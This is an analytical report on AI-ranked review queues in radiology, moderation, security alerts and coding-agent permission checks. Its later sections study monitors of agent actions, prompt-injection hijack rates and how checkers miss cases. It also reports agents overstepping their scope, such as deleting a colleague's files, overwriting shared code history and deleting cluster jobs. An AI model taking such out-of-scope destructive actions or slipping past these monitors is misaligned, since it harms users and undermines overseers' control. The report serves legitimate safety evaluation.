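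With a four-hour deadline, the reviewer in the example reaches about 97% of low-scored cases in time when 9 cases arrive an hour, but only about 30% when 9.9 arrive. So if ten harmful cases receive low scores, with ranking the reviewer still reaches nearly all of them in time on the quieter days and about three on the busier ones.

At 11 arrivals an hour, the backlog passes the four-hour mark after about a day and a half. From then on, every low-scored case comes too late, even though the reviewer opens each of them in turn and spends nearly nine-tenths of the working day doing so. An audit of this queue would find that a person had reviewed every closed case. For preventing harm, the organisation might as well have removed them and sent the reviewer home early. (Taking the newest low-scored cases first would rescue most of them, at the price of abandoning the rest.)

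Most kinds of harm have no sharp deadline after which review is useless. A post may do half its damage on the first evening and the rest over a month, so a late review can still prevent some of it. The calculation then needs an estimate of how harm accumulates, which most organisations don't have. It is still worth making a rough comparison between how long low-scored cases typically wait and how long it takes for most of the damage to be done. If the wait is several times longer, the system is removing cases from useful review, even if its designers say it only ranks them.

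### What happens in radiology

Researchers have studied these waits most in radiology, where hospitals record when each scan arrives and when its report is finished. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA modelled a department with one radiologist, an average reading time of 10 minutes and disease in 10% of scans. They assumed the software matched the average performance of 82 FDA-cleared products, flagging 95% of diseased scans and 11% of healthy ones. When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the software gets diseased scans read about 36 minutes sooner on average. In a quiet department the gain is only a few minutes, because few scans are waiting.

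With the same inputs, a diseased scan that the software fails to flag waits about 49 minutes, compared with 40 without the software. In this model, the radiologist sets aside the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, which makes unflagged scans wait slightly longer than under the rule used above. Even so, a wrong low score adds only about nine minutes to the wait in a department that keeps up with its work. The software provides no benefit if it flags none of the scans or all of them, since every scan then has the same priority.

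A low score can do harm even when the AI has made no mistake. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated brain scans at a load of 0.8 with software that looks for a blocked artery, a common cause of stroke. Some of the other patients had a subdural haemorrhage, an equally pressing bleed around the brain that the software doesn't look for. At the threshold that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, those with bleeds waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. When the threshold let through more false positives, their extra wait rose to around 50 minutes. The home address could be a similar case, since a classifier trained to find hate speech would be right to give it a low score.

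#### The Hamburg simulation

Average waits say little about the worst ones. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, looked at both. They timed 1,408 examinations at a university hospital in Hamburg, estimated how common eight findings were from 600 X-rays, and simulated about a million X-rays over 11,000 days. The AI ranked each X-ray by the most urgent finding it detected, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top. These are the times from X-ray to finished report for patients with a collapsed lung:

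| Reading order | Average, minutes | Longest, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI ranking that misses 18% | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI ranking that misses 5% | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| AI ranking that misses 18%, with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 |
| Ranking by a perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 |

Ranking more than halved the average wait but lengthened the longest wait by almost five hours, because the AI put some missed scans at the end of the list. Reducing the misses from 18% to 5% didn't shorten the longest wait. The lower miss rate required false alarms on 20% of the other scans instead of 5%, so the scans still missed presumably had more false alarms ahead of them.

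The typical missed scan probably took no longer than it would have without ranking. If the AI's correctly flagged scans waited at least as long as they would with a perfect classifier, the averages imply that the missed 18% averaged an hour or less, compared with 80 minutes without ranking. This is probably because many of these patients had a second finding that the AI did detect, which put their scans in the middle of the list instead of at the bottom. The harm from low scores was concentrated in a few very long waits. Each figure in the last column comes from a single scan out of roughly 38,000 simulated collapsed lungs, so it does not represent a typical outcome for a missed patient.

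Under the maximum-wait rule, the software gives the highest priority to any scan that has waited for a set time. In the simulation, this cut the longest wait for a collapsed lung by more than three hours and added only about three minutes to the average. For congestion, another of the eight findings, it cut the longest wait from 2,018 minutes to 1,357. The rule works without anyone identifying which low scores are wrong, so it protects against mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

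Even with a maximum waiting time, a patient with a collapsed lung could wait 16 hours, and Baltruschat and colleagues warn that setting the maximum too low would give every scan top priority. The rule also depends on spare capacity, which the simulation ensured by clearing the whole list every 24 hours. In the example with 11 arrivals and 10 reviews an hour, every low-scored case would eventually reach the maximum and join the flagged cases at the front. The reviewer would then have more top-priority cases than they could handle, and flagged cases would also wait longer and longer. An overloaded organisation would do better to reserve a fixed part of its capacity for low-ranked cases.

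#### Measurements in hospitals

One direct test supports the queueing model. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared chest scans from before and after a hospital introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. There were 4,694 scans before and 6,558 after, according to a summary by Aidoc, a company that sells triage software. During working hours, the average time to a report for patients with clots fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. The model had predicted a fall of 29.6 minutes. Outside working hours the fall was 2.8 minutes, too small to distinguish from chance. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital, but the gain did vary with the time of day, roughly as a model based on workload would predict.

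Reporting times also depend on how the software presents its result. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the list cut reporting times by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut them by 7.6%. The same article lists as an open question how to handle positive scans that the AI wrongly moves down the list.

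The most recent prospective study found much larger gains, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of ranking than they seem. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI. The median time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for the 28 critical X-rays. It also fell for normal ones, from 672 minutes to 64.

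Reordering alone can't speed up every category, since it only redistributes waiting time. In the second session the AI also drafted the reports, and the median time a radiologist spent on each one fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of drafting from that of reordering. Ranking plausibly accounts for the difference within the second session, where critical X-rays took 19 minutes and normal ones 64. In the first session, times did not differ significantly between categories.

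The study also doesn't show what happened to X-rays that the AI ranked too low. The closest examples are 33 cases in which the radiologists added a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, but the paper has no separate waiting times for them. Its waiting times are also measured from the start of a session, so they aren't the waits that patients experienced.

A shorter wait for review may not change what happens afterwards. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care. The trial turned AI ranking on some days and off on others, and measured how soon patients got a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis of lung cancer. The median was 53 days either way. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with ranking and 46 without, which was also not a clear effect. Something other than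 the X-ray queue evidently kept these patients waiting. Anyone who speeds up a moderation or security queue should likewise check that someone is ready to act on the reviewer's decision.

#### Should flagged cases always go first?

All these systems put flagged scans first. Cai and Zychlinski question this in *When AI Is Not Enough*. In their model, flagged and unflagged scans wait in separate queues, and some patients leave before anyone reads their scan. Radiologists get credit for correcting the AI's errors. When correcting a missed disease is worth 15 times as much as correcting a false alarm, and the AI's recall is low, the best policy is to read the unflagged scans first. As recall improves, it becomes better to read the flagged scans first.

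Whether this applies elsewhere depends on what a flag does. If the software takes down every post it flags, those posts are no longer doing damage, and a moderator who reviews them can only restore the harmless ones. The harmful posts it missed are still online, so such a platform would have good reason to spend more of its moderators' time on unflagged posts than the usual order allows. If a flag only moves a post up the list, the case for reading flagged posts first is much stronger, because one in twelve of them is harmful and still visible.

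### What doesn't carry over to the four queues

The biggest difference is the load. The radiology models describe departments that keep up with their work, as hospitals generally must. A platform that receives 10,000 posts a day and can review 2,000 has a load of 5, so its low-scored posts have no finite average wait. The finding that a missed scan waits only nine minutes longer therefore doesn't apply to such a platform, and the capacity table is the relevant calculation.

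In some queues, cases also don't arrive at random. One attack can set off hundreds of related alerts within minutes, and one news event can fill a moderation queue. Cases that arrive in bursts wait longer than the formulas predict, even if the average number per hour stays the same.

Uneven review times also lengthen waits, especially for security alerts and code. Suppose 99 reviews in 100 take four minutes and one takes 204 minutes because the alert needs a real investigation. The average is still six minutes, as in the example, but at 9 arrivals an hour the general formula puts the wait at about six hours instead of one for unflagged cases, and 36 minutes instead of six for flagged cases. *Queue & AI* describes how AI assistance can produce this pattern by shortening most tasks but making some errors that later take a long time to repair. People can then spend less time per task on average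 while tasks wait longer. A manager who plans staffing from the average review time alone will therefore underestimate the delay.

For posts, the harm from an hour of waiting isn't fixed. Gocmen and colleagues stress that nobody can perfectly predict how many views a post will get, and that the estimate changes while the post waits. Standard scheduling rules, which assume the harm from waiting is known, can perform well below the best possible in this situation. A low-scored post that suddenly starts to spread needs a new place in the queue, so a single score at the time of posting isn't enough. Unlike a collapsed lung, a post can also be designed to avoid detection. Attackers and abusive users may learn what gets a low score and aim for it, in which case the miss rate won't stay at 10 in 100.

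Pull requests and agent actions wait on hold, so the deadline argument mostly doesn't apply to them. The overload calculation also changes for agents. The formulas assume that cases keep arriving however long the queue is, but an agent that needs permission usually stops until it gets an answer. A user who runs five such agents will never have more than five actions waiting. If the user has too little time for review, the agents sit idle, and the user can end the delay at any moment by approving actions without reading them.

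## Comparing AI checks on agent actions with human approval

For permission prompts, it is badly wrong to assume, as the calculations so far have, that reviewers recognise every harmful case they open. A user who approves every prompt without reading it still counts as a human reviewer. This is the best argument for removing cases from review, because the human check that is lost may not have been catching much.

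### The break-even point

Suppose that people review every case and catch a share h of the harmful ones. With removal, the AI first picks out a shorter list, and people review only that. If the AI's recall is s and people catch a share h′ of the harmful cases on the shorter list, removal catches s × h′ of all harmful cases. It beats full review when

s × h′ > h, which means h′ > h / s.

With s = 0.9 and h = 0.8, h′ has to exceed about 0.89. In the running example, people who read all 10,000 cases would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If they read only the 1,080 flagged cases, which include 90 harmful ones, they have to catch at least 81 of those 90 to do better.

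| Share that full review catches (h) | h′ needed if s = 0.9 | h′ needed if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.00, for a tie |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Removing cases can't improve on full human review where people already catch more than the AI does. It also can't if people do no better on the short list than on the full one, because it adds the AI's misses to theirs. Reviewers have to spend some of the time saved examining the remaining cases more closely, as in the retina test by Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, where doctors spent it on extra opinions. When h is low, though, the improvement needed is small. Reviewers who catch 20% of harmful cases on the full list need to catch only a little over 22% on the short one.

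Full review in no particular order isn't the only alternative. People could read the flagged cases first and then the rest, which catches

s × h′ + (1 − s) × h″,

where h″ is the share of harmful cases that they catch among the unflagged ones. As long as the extra reading doesn't make them careless with the flagged cases, this can't do worse than removal. In the running example it gains at most 10 harmful cases a day for 8,920 extra reviews, and fewer if h″ is low.

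In coding agents, automatic checkers block a flagged action instead of passing it to a person, so h′ no longer applies and the system catches s. Removal then catches more if s is larger than h. But the checker also blocks some harmless actions, and usually no person is available to approve them.

### What auto mode does with an action

Claude Code's auto mode handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out:

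1. The software applies the user's own rules. A rule can allow a particular command, block it, or always bring up a prompt for it.
2. It lets through actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect afterwards.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

Many users had written rules so broad that they allowed almost any code to run. Auto mode suspends those rules because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

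The user is notified of each blocked action and can approve it from a list, but the agent tries something else without waiting for approval. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval, which needs a user at the keyboard. Some runs have no user present, and in March 2026 the software ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action now stays blocked and the agent carries on working.

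So even most blocked actions never need a decision from a person. OpenAI has a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The checker approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

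A person therefore decided three of the 720 cases. The checker approved the low-risk actions and refused most of the high-risk ones, so those cases never reached a person. A designer who wants a person to see certain actions has to name them in advance, which is the purpose of the rule that always brings up a prompt.

### What the checkers miss

Anthropic published error rates for its classifier in March 2026. The company measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The fast first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

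To measure the loss of recall, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so the classifier's recall on overreaches that nobody noticed is unknown.

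In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

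OpenAI's checker denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached and 99.3% in which hidden text was meant to hijack the agent. Synthetic cases may be easier to spot than real ones. By these figures, s is somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95 for the kind of overreach the companies test for. In line with the formula, Anthropic regards the classifier as a large improvement for users who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

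### How much users catch

Anthropic measured how often users catch dangerous commands in a coding study it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

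Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table is relevant to ranking because it shows that the testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed, where a second check would have been useful. They caught six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the 937 that the classifier caught. Requiring both approvals for each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

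Testers also seemed to become less attentive during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who click fastest.

#### Reasons for caution

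Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents work for longer without interruption. The study's testers worked in a test environment, with no files or customers of their own to lose. A developer about to delete a live database would presumably check more carefully. One clearly dangerous command mainly tests whether people read the prompt, not how well they judge ambiguous requests, where the classifier makes many of its mistakes.

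These objections could greatly raise the share of dangerous commands that people catch without changing the result. If real users were five times as attentive as the testers, they would catch 68% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 83% of the 52 real overreaches. The classifier is very probably a better check than a typical user when a command is plainly dangerous. It is much less clear that it is better than a careful engineer working on a system they know well. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

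The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and OpenAI's checker approves about 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't agree to everything. But they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure the same kind of attention as the approval rate.

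#### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

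This supports the tester study in a more realistic setting, but users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Also, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than manual approval ones, that alone would lower auto mode's figure.

Many users let agents run at least some commands without a prompt. For those commands h is zero, so the relevant comparison is with no human approval rather than careful approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

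Tests against deliberate attacks have had mixed results. In a commissioned evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded when the latest models ran without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. One of OpenAI's models was easier to hijack, and attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time without the checker and 6% with it. OpenAI has since updated the checker.

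### Limits that the user never stated

The checkers look much worse in an outside test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports running Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to affect. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

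| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On these tasks, s was 46% for Claude Code's checker and 7% for Codex's. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. A stronger model didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues gave the recorded actions to a more capable Claude model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. This was only because the model refused to carry out the second stage of the check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

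The main problem was missing information, as 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only a given user's files in a given environment. The share of out-of-scope actions approved fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False blocks also fell, to 2% or 3%.

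Some of Codex's remaining misses came from how it combines two ratings, one for whether the user authorised an action and one for how risky it is. It approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always with a remark that the effect was small or reversible. A designer can fix that by deciding which rating takes precedence.

The benchmark consists of vague requests, and the statements came from its answer key, so these miss rates don't describe ordinary work. But they do show an advantage of human approval, because the user knows which files they meant and the classifier has to guess. Nobody measured how well people would have done on the same actions. A person who read the prompt might catch the colleague's files at once if the prompt showed whose files they were.

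*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Better prompts would therefore raise h without any classifier.

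Human effort may be most effective before the agent starts. With the original requests, 91 of the three agents' 384 runs ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. One clear sentence from the user worked better than any of the checkers, although someone has to know what to put in it.

### Whether a shorter list makes people more careful

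Where flagged cases do go to a person, the argument for removal depends on h′ being higher than h. The usual reason to expect this is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Fewer prompts should therefore mean more attention to each.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine escalations use up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones. In the formula, a lower threshold raises s but may reduce h′. Suppose flagging 2,000 cases instead of 1,080 raises s from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers h′ from 0.85 to 0.80. The share caught falls slightly, from 76.5% to 76%, and the reviewers have nearly twice as much to read.

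*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code from their agents, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since heavy users may both run into more incidents and approve more. But it does suggest that warnings alone won't make people check actions more closely.

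#### A direct test with 18 actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions, while another group of 44 saw only the ten that a model had escalated. Those ten included all seven overreaches, so the model's recall was perfect and any difference between the groups came from the people.

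| | All 18 actions | Ten escalated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Time per prompt | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |

People with the shorter list spent about 50% longer on each prompt but didn't block more overreaches. They blocked slightly fewer, though the six-point gap could easily be chance in groups this small. One explanation is that 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody. Another is that participants didn't mind some of the overreaches, so paying more attention wouldn't have led them to block those. More than 80% in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

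A third group wrote general rules in advance, for example on spending money or deleting things. Given a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaches they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan's result is consistent with the success of the scope statements in the coding test, because those statements named exactly what the agent could touch, while most of these rules only postponed the decision.

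#### Rare cases are easier to miss

Another reason h′ might exceed h is that people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

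Flagging changes prevalence. In the running example it is 1% in the whole queue, 8.3% among flagged cases and 0.11% among the rest. If moderators behaved like the volunteers, h would be about 0.70 on the unsorted queue and h′ about 0.84 on the flagged cases. The AI's recall of 0.9 then gives these results for the day's 100 harmful cases:

| Arrangement | Cases read | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|
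| Full review in no particular order | 10,000 | 70 |
| Removal of unflagged cases | 1,080 | 76 |
| Ranking, read to the end | 10,000 | At most about 83 |

Removal does better here than unsorted full review, even though the moderators read only about a ninth as many cases. Ranking with full review does better still, but the last figure is probably too high because it assumes that moderators catch 70% of the harmful cases among the unflagged ones. At a prevalence of 0.11%, they would probably catch fewer. Volunteers who search images for a few seconds at a time are also only a rough guide to people who read posts or commands, so the size of the effect in any particular queue is less certain than its direction.

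The AI's score can make human review worse through automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

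A low score suggests to reviewers that a case is harmless. A moderator who sees that the post with the home address scored 3 out of 100 has a reason to move on, and the jokey caption is another. Hiding the scores would remove the first reason, but a position near the bottom of the list gives much the same hint. Reviewers could instead get unflagged cases mixed in with flagged ones, without labels. This would also raise the proportion of harmful cases in what they read.

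Anthropic's testers never saw the classifier's verdicts and still caught only 5% of the commands it missed, so some cases are evidently hard for both. Moderators may likewise miss harmful posts that the AI didn't flag. Reading all 8,920 unflagged posts at 30 seconds each would take 74 hours. The earlier estimate that a moderator needs most of a working day to find one more harmful post assumed that moderators recognize every harmful post they read. If they recognize only half (h″ = 0.5), finding one takes nearly two working days.

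### Monitoring after the fact

These comparisons all assume a queue that people were supposed to read. For much of what agents do inside AI companies, nobody was reviewing the actions, so h is zero. There, any method of selecting cases that sends some to a person adds human review.

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents this way. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that reads the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. The model gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and people investigate them. In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's deliberate tests. No real session reached the highest severity level.

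That comes to about seven moderate alerts a day, from a stream too large for any team to read. The monitor caught everything employees had reported, though employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how many harmful sessions the monitor misses in real traffic. So s is unknown, but s × h′ is above zero, and the monitor found problems that would probably have gone unnoticed.

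Anthropic's internal monitoring was less complete from February to July 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own account, one monitor read a quarter of the consequential actions from common coding tools, 0.2% of other traffic in which agents used tools, and a smaller share of the rest. About 50 sessions a week reached human reviewers. Sampling like this also removes cases from review, but at random and before any AI has scored them, so a session outside the sample cannot reach a person, however alarming it is.

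An agent deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters in a session that the monitoring did not cover. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

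Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, with protections against unintended actions such as deleting data. Most of the flagged incidents involved agents that misunderstood an instruction or pursued a goal too aggressively. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the same pattern, which offers some reassurance that the checkers' designers are targeting the right kind of error.

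Monitoring after the fact adds review only if the company keeps its existing checks. If managers see few alerts and therefore drop the permission prompts, the comparison is again between s × h′ and h, with the added disadvantage that review comes after the action. Even a quick investigation, at thirty minutes, is too late to save a deleted database that has no backup.

The delay can also be much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search through old records for models that had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. At one minute each, people would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read them, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the reading too. In August, the search found an incident that had happened in January.

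## Deciding which security alerts may be closed without an analyst

A wrongly closed security alert can stay hidden for months, so a team that wants to close alerts automatically should first decide how many missed attacks it can accept, and then consider how much work the software would save. Of the five language-model methods that Tsegai and colleagues compared, the one that sent the fewest alerts to analysts (8.5%) dismissed 54% of the attack-related alerts.

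### Collecting alerts with known outcomes

The team first needs past alerts whose outcomes it knows. Most teams can use their analysts' past decisions. These are plentiful and reflect real traffic, but an attack that an analyst dismissed is recorded as harmless, and software trained on the records may dismiss similar attacks. Researchers can instead stage an attack on a test network and label each alert by what caused it, as in the data that Tsegai and colleagues used. Those labels don't depend on an analyst's judgement, but both the attack and the office traffic are artificial.

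The test alerts should come from a later period than the alerts used to build the system, since a random split would let it learn from the same attacks it is then tested on. If an earlier version has been running, the team also has to leave out the alerts that version closed, because their only label is its own verdict.

### Choosing the measure

Suppose 100,000 past alerts include 100 attacks. One program closes every alert. Another escalates 10,000 alerts to analysts, including 95 of the attacks, and closes the rest.

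| | Closes everything | Escalates 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 100 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.994% |
| Investigation load | 0% | 10% |

Negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that were harmless, and investigation load is the share of all alerts that go to an analyst. The useless program has higher accuracy than the other program. It has a lower negative predictive value, but the gap looks trivial. A program that escalated 10,000 alerts and caught only half of the attacks would still have a negative predictive value of 99.94%, because attacks are so rare that almost any large set of closed alerts is nearly all harmless.

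Negative predictive values from different tests aren't comparable either. Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, scored 99.3% while missing 3.1% of attack-related alerts. The second program in the table misses 5% but scores higher, at 99.994%, only because attacks make up 0.1% of its alerts, compared with 18% in AIDA's test.

The number of alerts analysts must investigate also depends on how common attacks are. AIDA sent analysts 18.4% of alerts in a test where 18% were attack-related, which is close to the minimum. For a team that sees few attacks, the false positive rate is more informative. AIDA escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, and at that rate 100,000 mostly harmless alerts would produce about 1,200 false positives.

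In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) divided each investigation among several language-model agents and raised the F1 score for alerts that need action from 0.66 to 0.78. F1 combines recall with the share of escalated alerts that were real, so the score alone doesn't show how many attacks the system would miss.

The remaining choice is whether to count alerts or attacks. A security team should care most about the share of detected attacks left with no open alert, because one attack often sets off several alerts, and closing one may do no harm if another stays open. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counted both in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Language models that reviewed every alert removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that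 showed them an attack. Of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, 12 to 17 (31% to 44%) were left with no open alert.

### Setting the largest acceptable miss rate

A team can derive its threshold from the costs of the two errors. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of investigating a false positive. Escalating is cheaper when

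p > F / (F + M).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) illustrates this rule by weighting a miss ten times as heavily as a false positive, which gives a threshold of about 0.09. In the example, that ratio would again favor the useless program that closes every alert. Its penalty would be 100 × 10 = 1,000 units, while escalating 10,000 alerts would add up to 9,905 for the false positives and 50 for the misses.

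Escalating an alert is the better choice once a miss does more harm than about 104 false positives. At 15 minutes per investigation, those false positives would take 26 hours of an analyst's time, and a serious breach does far more harm than that. The formula is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false positive, which somebody has to estimate.

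Closing alerts without an analyst also requires scores that can be read as probabilities. Canale trained small language models for triage, and they reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a threshold on that number could not separate safe closures from dangerous ones.

A team can also set a limit on misses without assigning costs. It then moves the threshold until misses on past alerts stay within the limit, and calculates the share of alerts that the software would close.

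### A deployed system at Sophos

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that works this way, which the security company Sophos runs for organisations that outsource their monitoring. For each new alert, AACT looks up what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both at the same customer and at all customers. Two alerts count as similar if they are of the same type, or if they come from the same customer and involve the same entity, such as a user or machine. AACT also considers how recently the customer last had an alert of that type.

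A classifier uses this history to estimate the probability that an analyst would open an investigation. AACT closes alerts that score below the threshold and ranks the rest for the analysts, who can see each score and the main reasons for it.

In a test on past alerts, AACT could close 34% with misses limited to about 1.5%. The researchers had left out 728,834 alerts that AACT, which was already running, had closed. Including them raises the share to about 74%. Over six months of live use, AACT closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a miss rate of 1.36%. Sophos estimated the misses by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed.

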